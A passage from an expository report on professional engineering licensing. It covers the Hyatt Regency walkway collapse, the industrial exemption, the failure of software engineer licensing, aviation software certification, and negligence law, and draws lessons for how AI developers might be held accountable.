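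The societies wanted licence laws for status as well as safety. David Steinman, who built suspension bridges and founded the national society, promoted the laws as the best way for engineers to raise their public standing, according to NSPE's *Professional Regulation*. The laws may still have protected people, but this motive is a reason to look for evidence beyond the societies' own accounts.

### From degree to seal

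The usual route to a licence takes at least eight years. A candidate earns a four-year degree from an accredited programme, passes an examination on engineering fundamentals, works for four years under a licensed engineer, and passes a second examination on practice in one branch. The candidate may then use the title Professional Engineer and stamp drawings with a seal. Only a licensed engineer may seal plans and submit them to a public authority. Many states also require continuing education.

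Many candidates fail each examination. NCEES's *Squared* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, gives the results for the year to September 2025. On the fundamentals examination, 61% of first-time candidates passed in civil engineering and 69% in mechanical. Among people retaking it, 32% passed in civil and 37% in mechanical. On the practice examination in structural work, 61% of first-time candidates passed. Some states license structural engineers separately through a harder set of papers, and only 13% passed the one on how buildings carry vertical loads.

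Pass rates on the practice examination are highest among candidates with exactly four years' experience. They are lower among candidates with less experience, as one would expect if supervised work teaches something that a degree does not. They also fall steadily after the fourth year, probably because the strongest candidates sit the examination as soon as they can.

Every state had a licensing law long before the requirements became uniform. In the 1950s some boards gave only an oral examination, and many written exams included questions that someone trained in logic could answer without knowing any engineering. Thirty states gave the first common fundamentals examination in 1965. Texas, which passed its licensing law after one of the worst school disasters in American history, judged applicants on education and experience alone until 1992, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers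 and Land Surveyors. As a result, Texas engineers had difficulty getting licensed in other states.

Governors appoint most board members, and the members are mostly engineers and surveyors. Of the 582 people on the boards in 2025, 97 represented the public. The boards can reprimand engineers and suspend or revoke their licences.

The licence is mainly for people who design buildings, roads and water systems. Civil engineers took 63% of the 29,838 practice examinations, and chemical engineers took 2%. Only 26 people took the computer engineering examination, and the separate software examination no longer exists. The number of examinations is growing, though, and NCEES (2026) expected to give more than 100,000 of all kinds in the year to September 2026, which would be a record.

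### Responsible charge: the Hyatt Regency walkways

A licensed engineer who seals a drawing takes *responsible charge* of it, meaning the engineer must have directed the work and must answer for it. The collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, shows what this duty requires and how easily an engineer can neglect it.

The walkways crossed the hotel's atrium at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other. In the original design, both hung from the same six steel rods, which ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one. At each level, a nut on each rod supported the walkway's hollow steel cross-beams from below. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, found this impractical to build. It proposed one set of rods from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and another set from those beams down to the second-floor walkway.

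Suppose that one walkway puts a load *L* on each rod. The change had this effect:

| | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Rod between roof and fourth floor | 2*L* | 2*L* |
| Nut and beam at the fourth floor | *L* | 2*L* |
| Nut and beam at the second floor | *L* | *L* |

The lower walkway now hung from the upper one instead of from the rods, so the fourth-floor nuts and beams had to hold up both. The load on the upper rods did not change, so anyone who thought only about the rods could have missed the problem.

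On 17 July 1981, during a party, a nut pulled through one of the fourth-floor beams. Its share of the load moved to the other connections, which failed in turn, and both walkways fell onto the crowd. The collapse killed 114 people. Federal investigators estimated from a television crew's videotape that about 63 people had been on the two walkways. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the connection as originally designed would have held that night's load but still violated the city's building code. In a column on the case, Tara Hoke, the general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), puts the strength of the connection as built at about 30% of the required minimum (Hoke 2007). Since the change doubled the load, the original design would have reached about 60%.

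Jack Gillum was president of the structural engineering firm, and his seal was on its drawings. Daniel Duncan, another licensed engineer, ran the project under him. Havens telephoned to ask for a switch from one rod to two. Duncan approved it on the understanding that a written request would follow, but none did. Havens then got too busy and gave the detailed drawings to an outside firm, which assumed that somebody had already designed the connection and did no calculations. When a technician in Gillum's office asked about the strength of the rods and the switch, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect also asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was.

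The engineers had another chance to find the mistake when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid Gillum's firm extra to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in 1984. After hearing evidence for 27 days, a state commission found both engineers guilty of gross negligence, and the board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. The engineers appealed, and the Missouri Court of Appeals ruled against them in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). They mainly argued that structural engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. Gillum also told ASCE that he could not check everything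 himself, because he was responsible for about ten engineers who each supervised six or seven projects.

The judges held that a custom can't override a statute. Under Missouri law an engineer who seals any drawing for a project is responsible for the whole project, unless he attaches a signed statement disclaiming particular parts. Gillum had attached none, so he could delegate calculations but was still responsible for them.

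The case also shows how a licence relates to a code. The court described three kinds of steel connection. A fabricator's staff need no engineering training to look up a *simple* one in the steel industry's manual. A *complex* one carries extreme loads, or loads from several directions, and an engineer has to design it. A *special* one looks simple, but the manual doesn't give enough information to design it safely, perhaps because nothing else will hold the structure up if it fails. The walkway connections were special. Wilensky drew the same distinction between programmable knowledge and knowledge that takes judgement, and the mistake at the Hyatt was to treat a connection that needed judgement as a simple one.

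The judges added that the engineers would have deserved discipline even if the walkways had never fallen. Negligence here meant "conscious indifference to a professional duty". Unlike the victim in a malpractice suit, the board did not have to prove that the negligence had hurt anybody. So in theory a board can act on dangerous practice before a disaster. In this case it acted afterwards, and the appeal ended more than six years after the collapse.

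The engineers' society, ASCE, was more lenient than the state. Its conduct committee recommended expelling Gillum, but its board decided that he was "vicariously responsible" and not guilty of gross negligence, and suspended him for three years. Hoke (2011) reports that in October 1985 ASCE adopted a policy that made the engineer of record, whose seal is on the structural drawings, responsible for every steel connection.

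Both men were licensed, so licensing did not prevent the collapse. It did identify in advance the people who would have to answer for the design, which mattered a great deal once everyone involved had an explanation for why the connection was somebody else's job. AI developers have no equivalent. California's SB 53 imposes its duties on the company, and no individual has to put a seal on a model before its release.

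### The industrial exemption

The judges would not let Gillum pass responsibility to the fabricator, partly because its employees did not need licences. Missouri exempts a manufacturer's full-time employees who do engineering on its products. Many states have a similar rule, called the *industrial exemption*. Engineering Ethics Blog traces it to the 1930s, when the societies were lobbying for licence laws. Texas exempted the employees of private industry only in 1965, after companies complained that the requirement was unnecessarily restrictive. State laws mostly do not cover federal engineers either, although the Army Corps of Engineers requires licences for senior posts.

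As a result, most American engineers have no licence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* puts the licensed share at 19.1% for architecture and engineering workers, compared with 59.8% in legal occupations and 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians. The 19.1% is an imprecise figure for engineers because the group also includes architects, surveyors and technicians. An older NSPE estimate is 28%, or about 500,000 of 1.8 million engineers. NCEES counted 537,991 resident licence-holders in 2025, some of whom have presumably retired. The true share is probably between a fifth and a third.

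NSPE wants to end the exemption, arguing that every engineer in responsible charge of work that could affect public safety should have a licence (NSPE, 2014). One example in NSPE's *A Tale of Two Paradigms* is the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where the exemption meant that the law did not require licensed engineers. Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* adds that the exemption contradicts the engineering societies' ethics codes, which put public safety first.

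The most plausible argument for extending the licence is that it would give engineers bargaining power. An engineer whose right to work depends on refusing unsafe designs has more reason to refuse, and a manager who needs the engineer's seal can't simply overrule the refusal. Deepwater Horizon is weak evidence for this, since nobody knows whether a licensed engineer on the rig would have decided differently. Manufacturers can reply that they already pay for defective products in court, and that a car or a drug comes from a large team, so whoever sealed the design would be in Gillum's position, with far too much work to check. William Bracken, writing for Florida's licensing board, warns that a licence doesn't guarantee competent work and that lacking one doesn't make an engineer less capable.

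### Britain protects the title and leaves the work open

In Britain anyone may call themselves an engineer, and almost anyone may design a bridge if a client will hire them. The law instead protects certain titles, such as Chartered Engineer, which people may use only after a professional institution has assessed them and the Engineering Council has registered them. Chartered status is therefore a form of certification, although many clients and employers insist on it. Parliament has reserved a few jobs, such as supervising the construction of large reservoirs, for engineers whom the government has approved.

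American boards seem to consider Britain's chartered engineers about as well qualified as their own licensees. NCEES has a mutual recognition agreement with the Engineering Council, and by 2025 thirteen boards had adopted it. The systems differ more in how they treat people who fail to qualify or are later found guilty of misconduct. An institution can strip a British engineer of the title, but he can still design buildings for anyone who will hire him, whereas Missouri could stop Gillum and Duncan from practising there at all.

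The British arrangement also has an advantage, because a licensing board can punish people who are no danger to the public. In 2013 a red-light camera in Oregon caught a car belonging to the family of Mats Järlström, who had trained as an engineer in Sweden and had no American licence. He studied the standard formula for the length of a yellow light and found that it did not allow for drivers who slow down to turn. He sent his analysis to officials and journalists, and described himself as an engineer in letters to the state board. The board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence. Järlström sued, and in 2018 a federal judge ruled that Oregon's restriction on the word "engineer" violated the constitutional right to free speech. In 2020 the traffic engineers' professional institute revised its formula along the lines he had suggested.

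Boards can also apply the rules about seals to work that nobody has criticised. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E. v. Missouri Board of Architects*, a developer refused to pay its architect's fee and hired Bird, a licensed engineer, to finish the plans. Bird reviewed them, made the changes the planning commission wanted, and sealed every page. The board tried to discipline him in 2003 because he had not supervised the architect's earlier work, though no one argued that the finished plans were substandard. It relied on the section of the law that had made Gillum responsible for the Hyatt.

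### What economists have measured

Economists have long suspected that licences benefit licence holders more than customers, because when the state keeps some people out of an occupation, the rest can charge more. But licensing may also improve the quality of the work, and customers may willingly pay more for better work. Price alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because licensed work would cost more in either case.

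Kleiner and Soltas (2019), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license more than others. They used a model of the labour market to separate the effect of keeping workers out from any increase in how much customers value the service. If licensing only kept workers out, customers would buy less as the price rose, but they would cut back less if they also valued the service more. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. In the later version, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate that customers' greater willingness to pay offset 80% of the higher prices, so if a licence law added $100 to a bill, the typical customer would value the service $80 more and end up $20 worse off. Workers did worse than customers, since higher wages made up for only 60% of the cost of the extra training. The average licence law did more harm than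 good, though the results were better for occupations in which licensing was more common.

*Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing*, by Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, found that licensed workers had higher pay, better benefits and more job opportunities. The study left open whether this was because licensing restricts the supply of workers or because it gives them a reputation that the market values. It compared people who had licences with people who did not, so part of the advantage may come from the kind of person who gets a licence rather than from the licence itself.

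These results are weak evidence about engineers. Kleiner and Soltas estimated the effects of licensing from differences between states, but every state has licensed engineers since 1947. Engineering is also unusual among licensed occupations because the law covers it everywhere, yet most of the workforce is exempt. A more basic problem is that customers' willingness to pay is a poor measure of safety when the customer isn't the person at risk. The owner of the Hyatt paid for the structural engineering, but the people who died were guests at a party. If licensing prevents collapses, much of the benefit goes to people who never hire an engineer and isn't counted in this sort of estimate.

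There is little evidence on whether licensing improved safety. Johnston's remark about the maps concerned paperwork, and he had written the law. It is also hard to isolate the effect of licensing after the two disasters, because California set up its dam safety programme at the same time and Texas began requiring that a smell be added to natural gas. The children in New London died because nobody detected the gas, so if Texas had fewer gas explosions after 1937, the added smell would be a much better explanation than the licensing board. For steamboats, Langlois and colleagues could at least compare yearly explosion rates with the dates of the laws.

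A researcher could attempt the same for engineers, because the states passed their licensing laws over forty years. If detailed enough records of dam, bridge and building failures survive, the researcher could use them to check whether failures fell sooner in the states that acted early. Texas offers a narrower test, of the examinations rather than the licence itself. Its board admitted engineers without an examination until 1992 and required two afterwards, so a researcher could compare how often each group was disciplined for unsafe work at the same stage of their careers. The groups would still differ in other ways, since the 1992 rules also required an approved degree.

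## Why licensing did not take hold in software

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The national licensing exam ended in 2019 because almost nobody took it, even though software by then ran aircraft, medical devices and power grids.

### From a provocative name to a code of ethics

The phrase "software engineering" caught on after a conference that NATO's Science Committee sponsored in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the conference report, explains that the planners chose the phrase to be provocative, because it implied that people who made software needed the kind of theory and working discipline that other engineers already had. *The origin of "software engineering"* (Meyer, 2013) shows that the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger had already used it more than two years earlier.

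More than fifty people attended the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering at Garmisch. By Misa's count, 49% were from companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, 16% were from government, and only two people were independent consultants. State licences are mainly for engineers who sell their services to outsiders, so hardly anyone at the conference would have needed one.

A serious attempt to turn software engineering into a profession began in 1993. It was a joint project of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, and the IEEE Computer Society, part of the electrical engineers' institute (White and Simons, 2002, *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*). They worked on a code of ethics, a model curriculum, and SWEBOK, a guide to the "software engineering body of knowledge" that every practitioner should have.

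Adopting a code of ethics was the easy part of becoming a profession. Both societies accepted the code, which has eight principles. The second requires engineers to serve clients and employers in ways "consistent with the public interest". But Thompson, in *Developments in the fields of Software Engineering Professionalism, standards and best practice*, complains that much of the industry neglected professional questions altogether. In Wilensky's typical sequence, a code of ethics comes last, after the licence law, but software engineers had theirs while the field was still arguing about what its members should know.

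SWEBOK took much longer. A team in Montreal published its strategy in 1998 and a trial version in 2001, and was asking for new reviews in 2003. Kaner (2003) notes in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* that only about 500 people took part and just over 300 voted for the draft. Kaner, a software engineering professor and lawyer, thought the guide favoured paperwork-heavy methods that commercial developers had repeatedly refused to adopt.

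### Texas goes first

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a separate branch in June 1998. For nearly forty years it had licensed software people under other headings, such as electrical engineering. John Speed, the board's former executive director, explains the change in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999). Texas law restricted the word "engineer" to licence holders, with some exemptions. So many programmers had the word on their business cards that the board feared the rule would become an "undue business hardship".

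The law covered only some programming. Writing the control software for a power system counted as engineering because it required an engineering education. Writing a company's financial system did not count as engineering, but a programmer who sold that work as "software engineering" still broke the law by using the name. Employees could do either kind of work without a licence if they worked only on their employer's products and used the title only inside the company. Speed advised them to avoid the title altogether.

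No software examination existed, so the board required experience instead. Applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 if ABET had accredited their engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. Other branches of engineering usually required four years of work and two examinations. The board then asked the two computing societies to help it write a software examination, and they disagreed about the request.

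### The case for a licence

*Communications of the ACM*, the ACM's magazine, printed arguments for and against licensing. Opponents repeatedly objected that a licence guarantees nothing. Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, replied that a degree, years of experience and a mathematical proof of correctness don't guarantee good software either, yet people sensibly value all three. Medical licences don't stop every incompetent surgeon, but they improve the patient's odds.

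Frailey expected licensing to force the field to define and organise what it knew, and thought it might keep unqualified people away from systems that could hurt the public. Agreed standards of competence would also help customers seek redress and practitioners defend their work.

Frailey also made the political argument that computing people "do not control licensing", and that if they refused to help, somebody else would write the rules. One state's senate had passed a bill that would have let trade schools award engineering degrees, including in software. The main witness was a lobbyist for a trade school programme. The bill died in the other house.

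Speed argued that a client who hires an outside "software engineer" often can't judge the person's skill, so the title should carry some assurance. The IEEE Computer Society's supporters pointed to traffic control and the electrical grid, where bad software could harm people who had never chosen it. According to NCEES, the Society's survey of software engineers found that two-thirds of those working in industry favoured a licensing examination.

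*Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure* (Laplante, 2011) gives the example of a hot-pizza vending machine that explodes because of a software error and badly burns two people. A young entrepreneur with no formal education wrote the code in a basement and sold it to a vending company. The example illustrates the danger well but is a poor argument for licensing, because in most states the company could legally have had an unlicensed employee write the same code.

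### Why ACM withdrew

ACM withdrew in two steps, so some accounts date its withdrawal to 1999 and others to 2000. In May 1999 its council voted that licensing was premature, and ACM stopped helping Texas with the examination but stayed on the joint committee to work on SWEBOK. In June 2000 the council decided that the committee's work had moved towards licensing, called this misguided, and withdrew ACM from the committee.

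ACM's council opposed licensing mainly because it thought a licence would mislead the public. ACM's advisory panel had asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, and the board had answered, "To assure the public safety." The panel concluded that no test could do that. *Not Now, Not Like This* (2000), the council's explanation to members, said, "We do not have building codes for programs." A structural engineer's seal on a drawing certifies to a city that the design meets its code. A software engineer's seal would have had no comparable standard to refer to, but people might have trusted it anyway.

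ACM also set up a task force on safety-critical software under John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had earlier urged software engineers to learn from the history of steam boilers. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) reports that the task force unanimously rejected the engineering licence as a way to protect the public.

The examinations were one obstacle to licensing software engineers. Candidates in every branch first had to pass an eight-hour test of fundamentals that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. A computer science student who learned all that would have had little time left for computer science. The second half of the test could be specific to a branch, but only if at least 100 departments had accredited degrees in it, and Knight and Leveson knew of none in software. All the questions had to be multiple choice, because candidates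 had legally challenged marks that depended on an examiner's opinion. The task force doubted that anyone could test the design of safe systems that way. Revising an examination typically took three years, and most licences lasted for life.

SWEBOK did not help either, because it excluded by design the special knowledge that safety-critical systems require. The law also exempted nearly everyone who wrote such systems from licensing, because they worked for companies or the government.

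Canadian engineering associations had sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for teaching software engineering outside its engineering faculty, and some council members also suspected that licensing bodies saw programmers as a source of fees. In Andrew Abbott's terms, the lawsuit was an ordinary dispute between professions over jurisdiction.

The task force preferred other methods, including codes, government regulation, independent inspection of products and pressure from insurers. Much the same methods made boilers safer.

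### An examination with 81 candidates

The Texas licence had little effect. Thompson reports that the board issued few licences, all to people it had excused from the examination. Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi, who taught computer science at Rice University, had been sceptical from the start. Four years later, they wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) that no student had asked them about licensing, and that former students described it as basically invisible in Texas software companies. The law's one visible effect at Rice was that the course on software engineering became a course on "software construction".

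In 2006 the board stopped licensing people on experience alone, so software engineers had to pass an examination in another branch of engineering. The board, NSPE and two IEEE bodies then persuaded NCEES to create a national software examination. Ten state boards wrote letters of support. (NCEES and NSPE both date the end of licensing on experience alone to 2006, though a later article by the software examination's designers gives 2009.)

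The designers of the software engineering licensing exam wrote to 4,386 software professionals to ask what a newly licensed engineer should know, and 323 completed the survey. The designers settled on 80 questions in nine areas, from requirements and testing to maintenance, with 12 on safety, security and privacy. Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton predicted in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (2012) that ten states would require licences for people whose software could affect public safety, and that eventually every state would.

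The examination first ran in 2013, and 81 people took it in its first five sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the April 2017 sitting with other examinations that also ran once a year:

| Examination | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
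| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

NCEES counted 19 registrations for the April 2018 software engineering exam. NSPE says 17 candidates were approved, so two may have failed to qualify. NCEES has to review any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and it dropped the software exam after April 2019. Two-thirds of the industry may have liked the idea of an exam, but very few people had any reason to take it.

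### Testing the explanations

Licensing did not take hold in software partly because of the industrial exemption. Most programmers are employees, so the law never required them to have a licence. But the exemption also covers most chemical engineers, and 21 times as many people took the chemical engineering exam as the software exam in 2017, although far fewer people work in chemical engineering. Under the same state laws, about 40% of civil engineers but only 10% of electrical engineers held a licence in 2001.

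A better explanation is that nobody asked for a licensed engineer's seal on software. A city won't accept the plans for a bridge without one, so every firm that designs bridges needs at least one licensed engineer. David Parnas, a veteran software engineering researcher, calls such rules *demand-side legislation* and argues in *Software Engineering* (2021) that without them any progress on licensing developers is "almost inconsequential".

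In Britain, software engineers could become Chartered Engineers throughout the 1990s. They faced no test in thermodynamics, and long experience could often make up for missing formal training. Yet only a small minority applied, the consultant Trevor Burridge reported in a sidebar to Speed's article. He said employers left chartered status out of job advertisements because so few people had it, and people did not apply because employers did not ask for it. This is one consultant's impression, but it matches what happened in Texas. It also suggests that a more suitable American examination would not have been enough, and the experience with the 2013 examination, which tested only software, supports this.

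ACM opposed the licence because the field's knowledge was immature, but that does not explain why so few people took the exam. By 2012 the exam's designers had a syllabus, and the people they surveyed rated 44 of its 48 topics as important. Other branches of engineering got licences with less established knowledge. Wyoming passed its licensing law eighteen years before anyone had accredited an engineering degree. ACM's remark about building codes is more persuasive. Cities could require an engineer's seal on a bridge partly because the seal certified something definite, whereas no official knew what to require of a program.

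There is little sign that software companies campaigned against the Texas licence. They had no need to, since the industrial exemption already covered their employees. Parnas expects some employers to resist licensing because a licensed engineer is supposed to put public safety before the employer's profit, which is plausible. But the organised opposition to the Texas licence came from ACM, a leading practitioners' association. In Wilensky's histories, by contrast, the practitioners' association presses for a licence law.

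Software had also killed few people in ways the public noticed. No software failure, not even the Therac-25 overdoses, had been as shocking as the New London school explosion. But later deaths did not lead to licensing either. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and Parnas and others blame the design of the software. NCEES held the last software examination a month after the second crash, and two years later Parnas was still asking for a law requiring licensed developers. Deaths are a poor guide to when a state will act, since Wyoming had licensed engineers because of bad maps.

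### How aviation approves software

Aviation regulators control software without licensing programmers. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design, including its software. Companies usually satisfy the FAA by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA issued in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". Europe's regulator, EASA, accepts the same standard. Under its *AMC 20-115D* (2017), a company that chooses another method must show that it is equally safe.

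Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed, and the severity of the worst result sets the software's level. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and lower levels are for less serious failures. Each level has a list of objectives, and the developer must produce evidence for every one.

Reviewers then check samples of the evidence. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), a reviewer may pick one requirement and trace it through the design, source code and tests to the test results. Reviewers can also interview staff, watch the work, and check how much of the code the tests exercised. Before a certification flight, inspectors confirm that the aircraft has the approved version installed. A developer that later changes the code must analyse what the change could affect and repeat the necessary checks.

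The FAA can delegate much of this to approved engineers outside the agency, who sign a form stating that the software complies. Their personal signature is rather like a seal, but the FAA chooses who may sign, and each signature covers one version of one product.

DO-178C also avoids the problem that software has no plate thickness to specify, by requiring more evidence where a failure could do more damage. Its weakness is that the checks depend on the requirements being right. The FAA certified the 737 MAX, and the software at fault did roughly what its designers had specified, which was to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Tracing code back to requirements won't catch a dangerous requirement. Dobbe's distinction between a reliable component and a safe system applies here.

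### Which conditions hold for AI safety

Most AI safety engineers, like the Texas programmers of 1998, work on their employers' products, so the industrial exemption would cover them in most states. No customer or official asks for an individual's seal on a model. The field's knowledge is less settled than that of software engineering was when the SWEBOK team started work, and no disaster on the scale of New London has pushed legislators to act.

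It is unclear how hard AI companies would fight licensing. They have accepted outside auditors under the White House Accord, but Anthropic has defended its looser commitments as necessary for flexibility. Licensing would reduce that flexibility if engineers could lose their licences for approving an unsafe model.

AI differs from software mainly in that demand for outside checking has arrived early. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors, and an exemption for a company's own employees would not cover them. That requirement is the closest thing AI has to the demand-side law Parnas wants. But Illinois will not require the auditors to be licensed, so a credential for AI auditors could fail as the software examination did unless regulators or developers insist on it. Parnas also calls for an agreed set of capabilities, a licensing authority and a body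 that accredits degrees. AI safety has none of these, though ABET could eventually accredit its degrees.

Aviation's approach would avoid the need for a licence, and some of it would transfer easily to AI. A regulator could set levels by the harm a model might do and require more evidence at each higher level. Tracing requirements through the code would not transfer, because developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it, so there is no line of code to check against a rule such as "never help to make a nerve agent". The FAA's approach also depends on its power to keep an aircraft on the ground until the evidence is good enough. METR can criticise a weak safety case and California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but neither can stop a release.

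## How courts decide what counts as careful engineering

Courts put a different kind of pressure on AI developers by making them pay for the harm their models cause. Much of the law on this concerns *negligence*, the failure to take reasonable care. Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty by being less careful than the law requires, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

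When engineers are sued, the hardest question is often whether they breached their duty of care. The court has to decide how much care a reasonable engineer would have taken, and the obvious evidence is what other engineers do. In ordinary negligence cases, a jury hears that evidence and may reject it, but in malpractice cases against doctors and lawyers, the profession's own practice largely settles the question.

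### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds the evening before. Four other tows had already taken shelter because of a milder forecast that morning. The two tugs missed the evening broadcast because the only radios on board were the masters' private sets, which did not work. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner had done what nearly every other company did.

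In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because a radio was cheap, fairly reliable, and the only way for a tug at sea to learn of the danger in time. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". The barge company still bore half of its own loss because its barges' pumps had failed in weather that a sound barge should have survived.

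Hand also reasoned that when some people in a trade think a device is necessary, a court can decide that they are right and the rest "too slack". By this reasoning, the most careful AI developer can raise the standard for its rivals. If one developer pays a modest amount to have a monitor review everything its agents do, a jury could find the others careless for not doing the same. The Missouri judges in the Hyatt Regency case also refused to accept custom as an excuse, though they relied on a statute.

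### Putting a price on a precaution

Fifteen years later Hand wrote down a test for deciding which precautions are reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, sprang a leak and sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the bargee had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. Hand had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*):

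**leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L**

Most precautions reduce the chance of an accident without removing it, so *P* should be the size of the reduction. Suppose $2 million of better monitoring would cut an AI developer's chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. That is more than the monitoring costs, so a careful developer would pay for it.

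The answer depends heavily on the one percentage point. Here is the same $2 million precaution with other estimates:

| Cut in the chance of an accident (percentage points) | Expected saving | Is leaving it out negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $50,000 | No |
| 0.1 | $500,000 | No |
| 0.4 | $2 million | Borderline |
| 1 | $5 million | Yes |
| 5 | $25 million | Yes |

In the 1880s, someone could have reasonably estimated the risk of a factory boiler exploding from the yearly count of explosions. Nobody has a comparable record for the AI accidents that matter most, and Anthropic's own risk report gives its estimates in words, not numbers. One expert could honestly testify that better monitoring would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, another could honestly say 5, and the jury would have no way to choose between them.

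A very large loss does not solve this problem. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%, a figure quoted in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI companies in November. If *L* is the death of billions of people, a probability anywhere near 25% would make almost any precaution compulsory. But applying the formula requires an estimate of how much one precaution at one company would reduce the risk, and a forecast about the whole future of AI doesn't provide that estimate.

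When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, lawyers argue about particular omissions, such as a test nobody ran or a warning nobody gave. Hand did much the same in the tug case when he asked, without any calculation, whether a cheap radio would have kept the tugs in shelter. Codes and customs therefore matter a great deal in court, even though they don't bind a jury, because they are often the only firm evidence of what a careful person would have done.

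### Who can sue, and for what

For most of the nineteenth century, a careless manufacturer was usually liable only to its own customer. After a paper company's boiler exploded and damaged a neighbour's buildings, a New York appeals court held in 1873 that the neighbour could not recover damages from the boilermaker, partly because the two had no contract.

*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) changed the rule. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was injured when a defective wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use its product, if careless manufacture would endanger life and limb. Buick could not blame its supplier, because it was responsible for the finished car.

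Cardozo left open whether MacPherson could also have sued the wheel maker. Later courts let victims sue the makers of defective components. This matters for AI because many companies build their products on another company's model. If a hospital's triage assistant runs on a model from OpenAI or Google, the company that sells the assistant is in Buick's position and the model developer is in the wheel maker's.

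Negligence law mostly covers injuries and damaged property. Under the *economic loss rule*, a person who has lost only money generally can't sue for negligence and has to rely on a contract. If a faulty billing program costs a hospital a million dollars and hurts nobody, the hospital can recover only what its contract allows, and software contracts usually limit that amount. Most software failures cost money without injuring anyone, so the rule has protected programmers from many lawsuits.

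Since the 1960s most American states have also allowed victims to sue over a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, a rule called *strict liability*. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as one bad wheel in a thousand. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so claims about AI usually concern the other kinds of defect, a dangerous design or a missing warning. Liability for designs is less strict, because many courts ask whether a safer alternative was available at a reasonable cost. That test is close to Hand's formula and fails in the same way when nobody knows the probabilities.

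### Malpractice and Bryan Choi's argument

The standard for doctors and lawyers is *customary care*. The jury asks whether the defendant did what competent members of the profession do, and it may not decide that the profession's usual practice is careless. A practitioner who follows a respectable minority school of thought also meets the standard. Experts usually have to explain the custom to the jury, and in many states a member of the profession must sign a certificate that the claim has merit before a court will hear it.

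Courts have refused to extend this standard to software developers. In the leading case, a 1992 dispute between Staten Island Hospital and a computer company, a federal judge listed the marks of a profession: long formal training, a licence, a code of ethics stricter than the market's, and discipline for those who break it. The judge found that software developers lacked them. Choi (2021) argues in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* that this is the wrong test. Early twentieth-century sociologists drew up such lists by describing medicine, law and the clergy, and many occupations have since acquired the listed traits without persuading a court that they are professions.

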